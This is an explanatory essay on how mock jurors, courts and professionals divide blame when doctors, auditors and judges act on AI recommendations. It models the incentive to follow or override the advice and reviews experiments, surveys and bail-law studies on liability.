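An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a defendant in American courts. If adding another party reduces the user's blame, excluding the AI might increase it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens to the AI's share of the blame.

In one experiment, 199 American mock jurors with university degrees each judged two of four invented lawsuits. In every lawsuit, someone had used a generative AI system and another person had lost $100,000. The jurors divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the user, the company that provided the AI, and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and divided the 100% again between the other three.

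Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. They did so most often when the AI had leaked an author's manuscript (40% of judgments) or deleted a business's data (37%). In the other two cases, where the AI had not clearly contributed to the harm, they did so in 16% and 9.5% of judgments.

Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically at first, then handled the AI's 15% in different ways:

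| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three, at first** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **Participant A, without the AI** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| **Participant B, without the AI** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **Participant C, without the AI** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B scaled up the other three shares to add up to 100% again. Participant C blamed the victim and the user more and the company less, although the company had provided the AI.

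Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when some of the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on where one thinks that share should have gone. One view is that the company should take all the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73%), and participants B and C both count. If scaling up is neutral, only judgments like participant C's count, and these were 26 of the 95 that they could measure this way (27%).

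According to the published counts, the user's share of the fault rose in 48 of the 97 judgments, and it rose by more than scaling up would explain in 16 of the 95. Even the lower figure may be slightly too high, because some people would probably have changed their answers anyway, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time without hearing that AI can't bear it.

Readers should therefore be cautious about any experiment in which observers could blame the machine. Liu and Li's participants put more responsibility on the AI than on a reviewer who merely confirmed its work, but a court could not assign any to the AI. The reviewer's share would then probably rise, though in most cases by no more than a proportional amount. The verdict experiments on radiologists do not need this correction, because participants could find only for or against the radiologist.

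State law determines how much more a user pays when assigned a larger share of the fault. If each defendant pays only for their own fault, participant B's change from 35% to 41% would add $6,000 to the user's share of the $100,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who bears some of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues favour this rule for companies and users who were careless with generative AI, mainly because the company is more likely to have the money. But a doctor with malpractice insurance could also pay, and might end up covering the company's share. Jurors probably wouldn't adjust their findings to prevent this. When Nguyen and colleagues explained such rules and showed participants what each defendant would owe, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold at which the payments changed sharply.

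The users in these lawsuits were not professionals deciding whether to accept a recommendation. One was a fan who cloned an influencer's voice, and another was a restaurant owner who gave an AI system the password to a shared server. A third passed an AI diet plan on to a friend, but the harm came from the user's own added suggestion to fast. The editor who uploaded the manuscript was a professional, but he wanted the AI to do his work rather than advise him.

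Every lawsuit also included the company as a defendant, while a patient may sue only the doctor. Jurors who blame the AI could not then assign its share of the fault to the company. They might blame the doctor more, or decide that the doctor was not negligent. Nguyen and colleagues' participants could not find every defendant blameless, because their percentages had to add up to 100.

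## What the pattern of blame gives users reason to do

The verdicts on the missed brain bleed let us put rough numbers on Baird's warning that radiologists have a reason not to disagree with AI. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system disagree about a scan, and siding with the wrong one will harm the patient. Let q be the chance that the AI is right. We measure blame as the share of mock jurors who find a breach. Let F be that share when the patient is harmed after the radiologist follows the AI, and O the share when the patient is harmed after the radiologist overrides it.

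A radiologist who follows the AI makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, and one who overrides it makes a mistake with probability q. Their expected blame is:

following: (1 − q) × F

overriding: q × O

A radiologist who cared only about blame would follow the AI whenever following had the lower expected blame, which is when

q > F / (F + O)

If jurors blame both mistakes equally, this threshold is 0.5, and the radiologist should side with the advice or their own judgment, whichever is more likely to be right. This is also best for the patient if both mistakes are equally harmful. If jurors blame overriding more, the threshold falls below 0.5, and the radiologist has a reason to follow some advice that is probably wrong.

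In the bleed case, 72.9% of mock jurors found a breach when the radiologist had overridden a correct flag, and 50% did when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. With those figures, following the AI carries less expected blame than overriding it whenever the AI's chance of being right is above 41%. If that chance is 45%, overriding is better for the patient, but expected blame is 0.33 for overriding and 0.28 for following.

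The other verdicts give thresholds closer to 0.5:

| | F | O | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bleed, one reading with the flag visible** | 0.50 | 0.729 | 0.41 |
| **Bleed, first reading done without AI** | 0.50 | 0.529 | 0.49 |
| **Bleed, jurors told that half the AI's flags are wrong** | 0.50 | 0.488 | 0.51 |
| **Lung cancer** | 0.635 | 0.787 | 0.45 |

On these figures, reading the scan first without AI removes nearly all the distortion. But the table assumes that reading the scan first doesn't change F. A radiologist who correctly reports no bleed, sees the AI's flag and then changes the report leaves a record of abandoning the right answer. Jurors might hold that against the radiologist, although Pezzo's participants were lenient towards a doctor who did much the same.

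### Blame for acting on a false alarm

F is the least well-supported number in these calculations. A radiologist who sees no bleed but follows the AI's wrong flag reports a bleed that isn't there, so a stroke patient may not get the drug they need. No experiment on radiologists has collected verdicts on that mistake. The 50% figure comes from a case in which the AI and the radiologist agreed, and both missed a bleed.

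The radiologist and the AI can disagree in two ways, and the experiments provide only half of the figures needed for each:

| | AI flags a bleed, radiologist sees none | AI finds none, radiologist suspects a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist wrongly follows** | Reports a false alarm: not tested | Misses a bleed: about 50%, if jurors treat heeding like agreeing |
| **Radiologist wrongly overrides** | Misses a bleed: 72.9% | Reports a false alarm: not tested |

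Suppose only 10% of jurors would find a breach after a false alarm. When the AI flags a bleed, the threshold for following it is 0.10 / 0.829, or about 0.12, so the radiologist minimises blame by following a flag with a one-in-eight chance of being right. When the AI finds no bleed but the radiologist suspects one, the threshold for accepting the all-clear is 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83, so the radiologist minimises blame by overriding the AI unless its all-clear is at least 83% likely to be right. In both situations, the radiologist avoids blame by reporting a bleed even when there probably isn't one, which means deferring to the AI only when it is the more cautious of the two.

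McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a reason to expect a small F. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may face some penalty from an insurer, but a malpractice suit is unlikely. If following a flag only means another scan, the chance of a lawsuit is close to zero. Withholding a stroke drug from someone who needed it is much more serious.

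Once a patient has been harmed, observers don't seem especially forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice. The chemotherapy surveys included harm from acting on a mistaken recommendation. Under the rough conversion of ratings into verdicts used earlier, about 18% of jurors in 2020 would have found against the doctor who followed the AI's nonstandard advice, and 28% against the doctor who overrode it. That gives a threshold of about 0.4, compared with about 0.47 for the American replication by Tacconelli and colleagues. The threshold can therefore be very low only if false alarms rarely cause harm or lead to a lawsuit.

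The best threshold for the patient may not be 0.5 either. If missing a bleed is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the patient is better off when the radiologist acts on any chance of a bleed above 20%, so some of the caution that blame encourages also benefits the patient.

### The extra penalty for going against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess study how such a penalty changes decisions. In their model, someone chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as ordering a test or sending the patient home. Each kind of mistake has a cost, and a mistake made against an algorithm's recommendation has an additional cost. They call preferences of this kind *recommendation-dependent*. When the algorithm recommends the safe action, the person takes it if the chance of a bad outcome is greater than

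cost of needless caution / (cost of needless caution + cost of a miss + extra cost of a miss against advice)

In the threshold F / (F + O), O is the blame for any miss plus the additional blame for overriding. In the bleed case, 56.3% of jurors found a breach when there was no AI, so overriding the flag added 16.6 percentage points. If blame for a false alarm (F) is 0.10, that extra blame lowers the threshold only from 0.15 to 0.12. If F is 0.50, the threshold falls from 0.47 to 0.41. When false alarms attract little blame, most of the pressure to report a doubtful bleed would exist without any AI.

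A larger penalty could lead the doctor to ignore much of what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the doctor and the algorithm each have a separate signal between 0 and 1, and the chance of a bad outcome is the average of the two. Both kinds of mistake count equally. If the algorithm's signal is 0.6, the doctor should take the risky action when their own signal is below 0.4. But if a miss against the algorithm's advice counts twice as much as any other mistake, the doctor will take the risky action only when their own signal is below about 0.07, so even quite reassuring information about the patient no longer affects the decision.

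Decisions can then be worse than if the doctor had never seen the algorithm's output. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing algorithms to recommend the safe option less often, or to give no recommendation when their predictions are uncertain. They also consider a burden that applies to every departure from the advice, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. A person facing that burden may follow advice they know to be wrong. Requiring doctors to justify overrides, but not agreement, in writing would create such a burden.

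### How often a disputed flag is right

How much these thresholds matter in practice depends on q. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, a 2023 study in an emergency department, 39 of a bleed-detecting AI's 90 flags were false. A flag therefore had a 57% chance of being right, and someone who couldn't read the scan should have followed it at any of the thresholds above. The answer might differ at another hospital. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) questioned a different system's usefulness in similar departments because the system produced so many false positives.

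The chance that a flag is real is much lower, about 1% by the earlier estimate, once a good radiologist has looked and found nothing. At that value of q, overriding minimises blame unless F is below about 0.01. Blame should therefore matter mainly on scans where the radiologist is unsure, or where following the flag has almost no downside, as when it only means recommending another scan.

### Whether to use an aid at all

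Radiologists and hospitals also decide whether to use AI in the first place, and this decision needs a separate calculation. Let s be the share of the radiologist's remaining missed bleeds that the AI flagged. Average blame for a missed bleed with AI is then

0.50 × (1 − s) + 0.729 × s = 0.50 + 0.229s

Without AI, expected liability *per missed bleed* is 0.563. Using AI raises it if the AI flags more than about 28% of the bleeds the radiologist still misses. With the lung cancer verdicts, the threshold is only about 11%.

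But a radiologist who uses AI should also miss fewer bleeds. Suppose a radiologist would miss 100 bleeds without AI, and an AI system flags 80 of them. If every remaining miss caused harm and went to a jury, the expected number of findings of breach would depend on how many of those flags the radiologist heeded:

| | Bleeds still missed | Missed despite a flag | Expected findings of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
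| **No AI** | 100 | – | 56 |
| **Heeds 10 of the 80 flags** | 90 | 70 | 61 |
| **Heeds 17** | 83 | 63 | 56 |
| **Heeds 40** | 60 | 40 | 39 |

A radiologist who heeds at least 17 of the 80 correct flags has lower expected liability than without AI, even though most of the remaining misses look worse to a jury. More generally, AI lowers expected liability if it reduces missed bleeds by more than 23%, even if it flagged every bleed the radiologist still missed.

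The 28% figure is less reliable than this conclusion because it depends on jurors being more lenient when the AI also missed the bleed, and that difference was not statistically significant. If the AI's agreement gives no protection, any flagged miss raises the average blame per bleed, but the radiologist in the table still needs to heed only 19 flags instead of 17.

The calculation leaves out false alarms and any errors that AI leads the radiologist to make. It also assumes that jurors will keep accepting radiologists who work without AI. If jurors come to expect AI, the 56 in the first row will rise.

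Economists have modelled the same choice with payment included. Dai and Singh (2021), in *AI on Call*, consider a physician who weighs insurance reimbursement against possible liability when deciding whether to use AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) adds a company that chooses how accurate to make its AI for each of two groups of patients. For a group that the AI may serve less well, payment leads physicians to use the AI too often when liability is low, and fear of liability makes them use it too little at intermediate levels. When liability is high enough, the company makes the AI equally accurate for both groups, and physicians again use it too often because they are paid to.

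### Auditors facing a lawsuit

These calculations predict behaviour only if professionals know roughly how observers will judge them. The medical students in Pezzo's study accurately guessed what laypeople would think, but the participants in Feier and colleagues' delegation experiment apparently did not foresee that others would treat them leniently for handing a task to a machine.

The most direct experimental evidence that professionals respond to expected blame comes from auditing. Gomaa and colleagues gave 118 audit practitioners a case with a decision aid and varied the risk of litigation and the risk that the client's internal controls would let errors through. The auditors relied more on the aid when either risk was high.

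The aid's recommendation was deliberately unrealistic. According to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a seminar abstract about the same experiment, the auditors appeared to defer to it anyway when both risks were high. Auditors who relied heavily on the aid had little confidence in their final decisions, but believed using it would help them defend those decisions in court.

The auditors relied heavily on the aid but had low confidence, as one would expect if they thought the advice might be wrong but that overriding it would be harder to defend. If they had simply trusted the aid, following it should have made them more confident. But a higher risk of litigation could also have made them more cautious in general, and following the aid may have seemed the cautious choice. The case was also invented, and the auditors reported relying on decision aids fairly little in practice, mainly because they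 were unsure of the aids' accuracy and had no refresher training.

### What clinicians fear

Interviews and surveys show that some clinicians worry about overriding AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and 20 agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. One wrote that the AI could "frame" them. Part of the concern was that the AI's output sometimes arrived after the radiologist had signed the report.

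Stroud, Curtis and colleagues heard a similar worry when they interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors at an American health system for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One family doctor imagined software flagging a patient as a suicide risk. The doctor talks to the patient and concludes there is no immediate danger, but the patient later dies by suicide, and the flag is on record.

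Other clinicians fear the opposite accusation. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned that a doctor who relied on AI without thinking critically could be negligent. One also worried about having to document whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Three of the 20 British clinicians interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation, while two thought AI could help them justify their decisions.

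A physician who expects more blame for careless reliance than for overriding has an F larger than O in the threshold, and should follow the AI only when it is clearly more likely to be right. Knowing that a doctor is afraid of being sued is therefore not enough to tell whether that fear makes them more likely to follow the AI or to override it.

Most large surveys don't separate these fears. *How are GPs using AI?*, from the British health think tank Nuffield Trust, reports that 89% of family doctors who did not use AI and 80% of those who did were worried about professional liability. Nuffield Trust expects many doctors to avoid AI in clinical work until it is clear who is at fault when things go wrong. A 2025 review, *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, combined four surveys and estimated that 38% of clinicians were concerned about accountability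 for misdiagnosis, but the individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%.

American physicians increasingly use AI despite worrying about liability. In AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of physicians said they used it professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, although clear liability rules were the regulatory change they most wanted. The 2026 survey included 1,692 physicians, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*. But the most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes, which don't usually give a doctor a diagnosis to accept or reject.

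### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* reports an experiment on whether responsibility changes what physicians do. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 after each diagnosis, and could revise their answer if the two differed. Liu and Wu told some physicians that they bore full responsibility and others that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group received a reminder about responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, which Liu and Wu call *dynamic* responsibility. A control group received no instructions about responsibility.

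| | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| **Control** | 59% |
| **Full responsibility** | 60% |
| **Equal responsibility** | 50% |
| **Dynamic responsibility** | 72% |

Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more, and revised their diagnoses more often, than those in the full responsibility and control groups. A lower threshold is one possible explanation for the equal group. A physician who bears all the blame for a mistake, whether they followed the AI or overrode it, has a threshold of 0.5. If the AI's developers take half the blame when the physician followed it, but none when the physician overrode it, the threshold drops to 0.33.

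That doesn't explain why the dynamic group was so much more accurate than the equal group, when both accepted the AI's advice at about the same rate. Perhaps the reminders led physicians to check the advice before accepting it, whereas the idea of shared responsibility made them less careful. Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The patients were also invented, so the physicians could not be sued over their decisions.

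### Bail judges and risk scores

Courts provide better evidence from real decisions. Before deciding on bail, American judges often see a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Litigants can't normally sue judges over their rulings, but judges can suffer politically if someone they release commits a serious crime.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change to Kentucky's bail law. Judges there could already hear whether a risk score rated a defendant low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Officials still calculated the scores the same way, and judges could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

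Once judges received the recommendation, their decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. This increase would be expected if the recommendation gave judges cover in case a released defendant committed a crime. If they cared only about the information in the score, the recommendation should have made little difference, because it followed directly from a rating they could already hear.

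Some of that increase could have come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had used the scores in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges could easily have recognised those defendants as low-risk without a score.

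This is strong evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the law, or because they learned from it what other officials considered normal. The 2025 version referred to judges' liability, but in a more recent abstract Albright says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

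*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges' decisions when public scrutiny increases but the algorithm stays the same. Judges facing re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rates at which defendants missed court or were arrested again changed little.

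The timing makes it hard to attribute this to better information or growing trust in the algorithm. But the recommendations were to detain, and judges who want to look tough on crime before an election might detain more people even without them. Fear of blame explains both possibilities, but only one involves the algorithm. As McLaughlin and Spiess note, a judge who detains a harmless defendant is unlikely to face scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, a needless scan exposes a radiologist to less blame than a missed bleed.

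Judges don't always use risk scores, however. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in one state. The judges routinely ignored their risk assessment tool, which interviewees called "useless" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it. A judge runs little risk of blame for overriding a score that nobody else looks at. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that judges consider their own legitimacy when deciding how to use risk scores, while facing legal, bureaucratic and political pressures that can conflict.

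### Insurance, rare trials and professional pride

For most doctors, the financial incentive is probably small. At the rate Ben Strong gave, an average radiologist faces one malpractice claim every seven years. Even if every claim involved an overridden flag and went to a verdict, an extra 16.6 percentage points of blame would mean one more loss per six claims, or about one every 42 years. But most claims settle, few are likely to involve AI, and malpractice insurance usually pays the compensation.

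Doctors might fear things that insurance doesn't cover, such as years of litigation or damage to their reputation. In one survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, more than 52% of breast imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. Doctors may also be unsure what their insurance covers. HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians' collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* describes an earlier survey of 1,081 physicians, who said they would be more willing to adopt AI if malpractice insurance covered its mistakes.

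Hospitals and insurers handle many more claims than any one doctor, so even a modest difference in verdicts could matter to them. Brian Sheppard told Penn State that evidence like that from the brain-scan study can help them decide whether to buy an AI product, what workflow to require and whether to settle a case. A radiologist who never thinks about jurors might still follow the AI, or read every scan twice, because an employer requires it.

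Professional pride discourages deference to software. Radiologists train for years to read scans, and many will report what they see even when the software's result differs. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a 2026 evaluation of chest X-ray software in the National Health Service, found that liability was radiologists' main legal and ethical concern before the software arrived. Some were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, reasoning that they knew the patient's history and had earlier images to compare, while the software analysed a single X-ray.

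The radiologists also came to believe that the software had not made liability a bigger problem. The patients and members of the public in the evaluation agreed that liability was not yet an issue, but they expected patients to become less tolerant of mistakes as confidence in the software grew.
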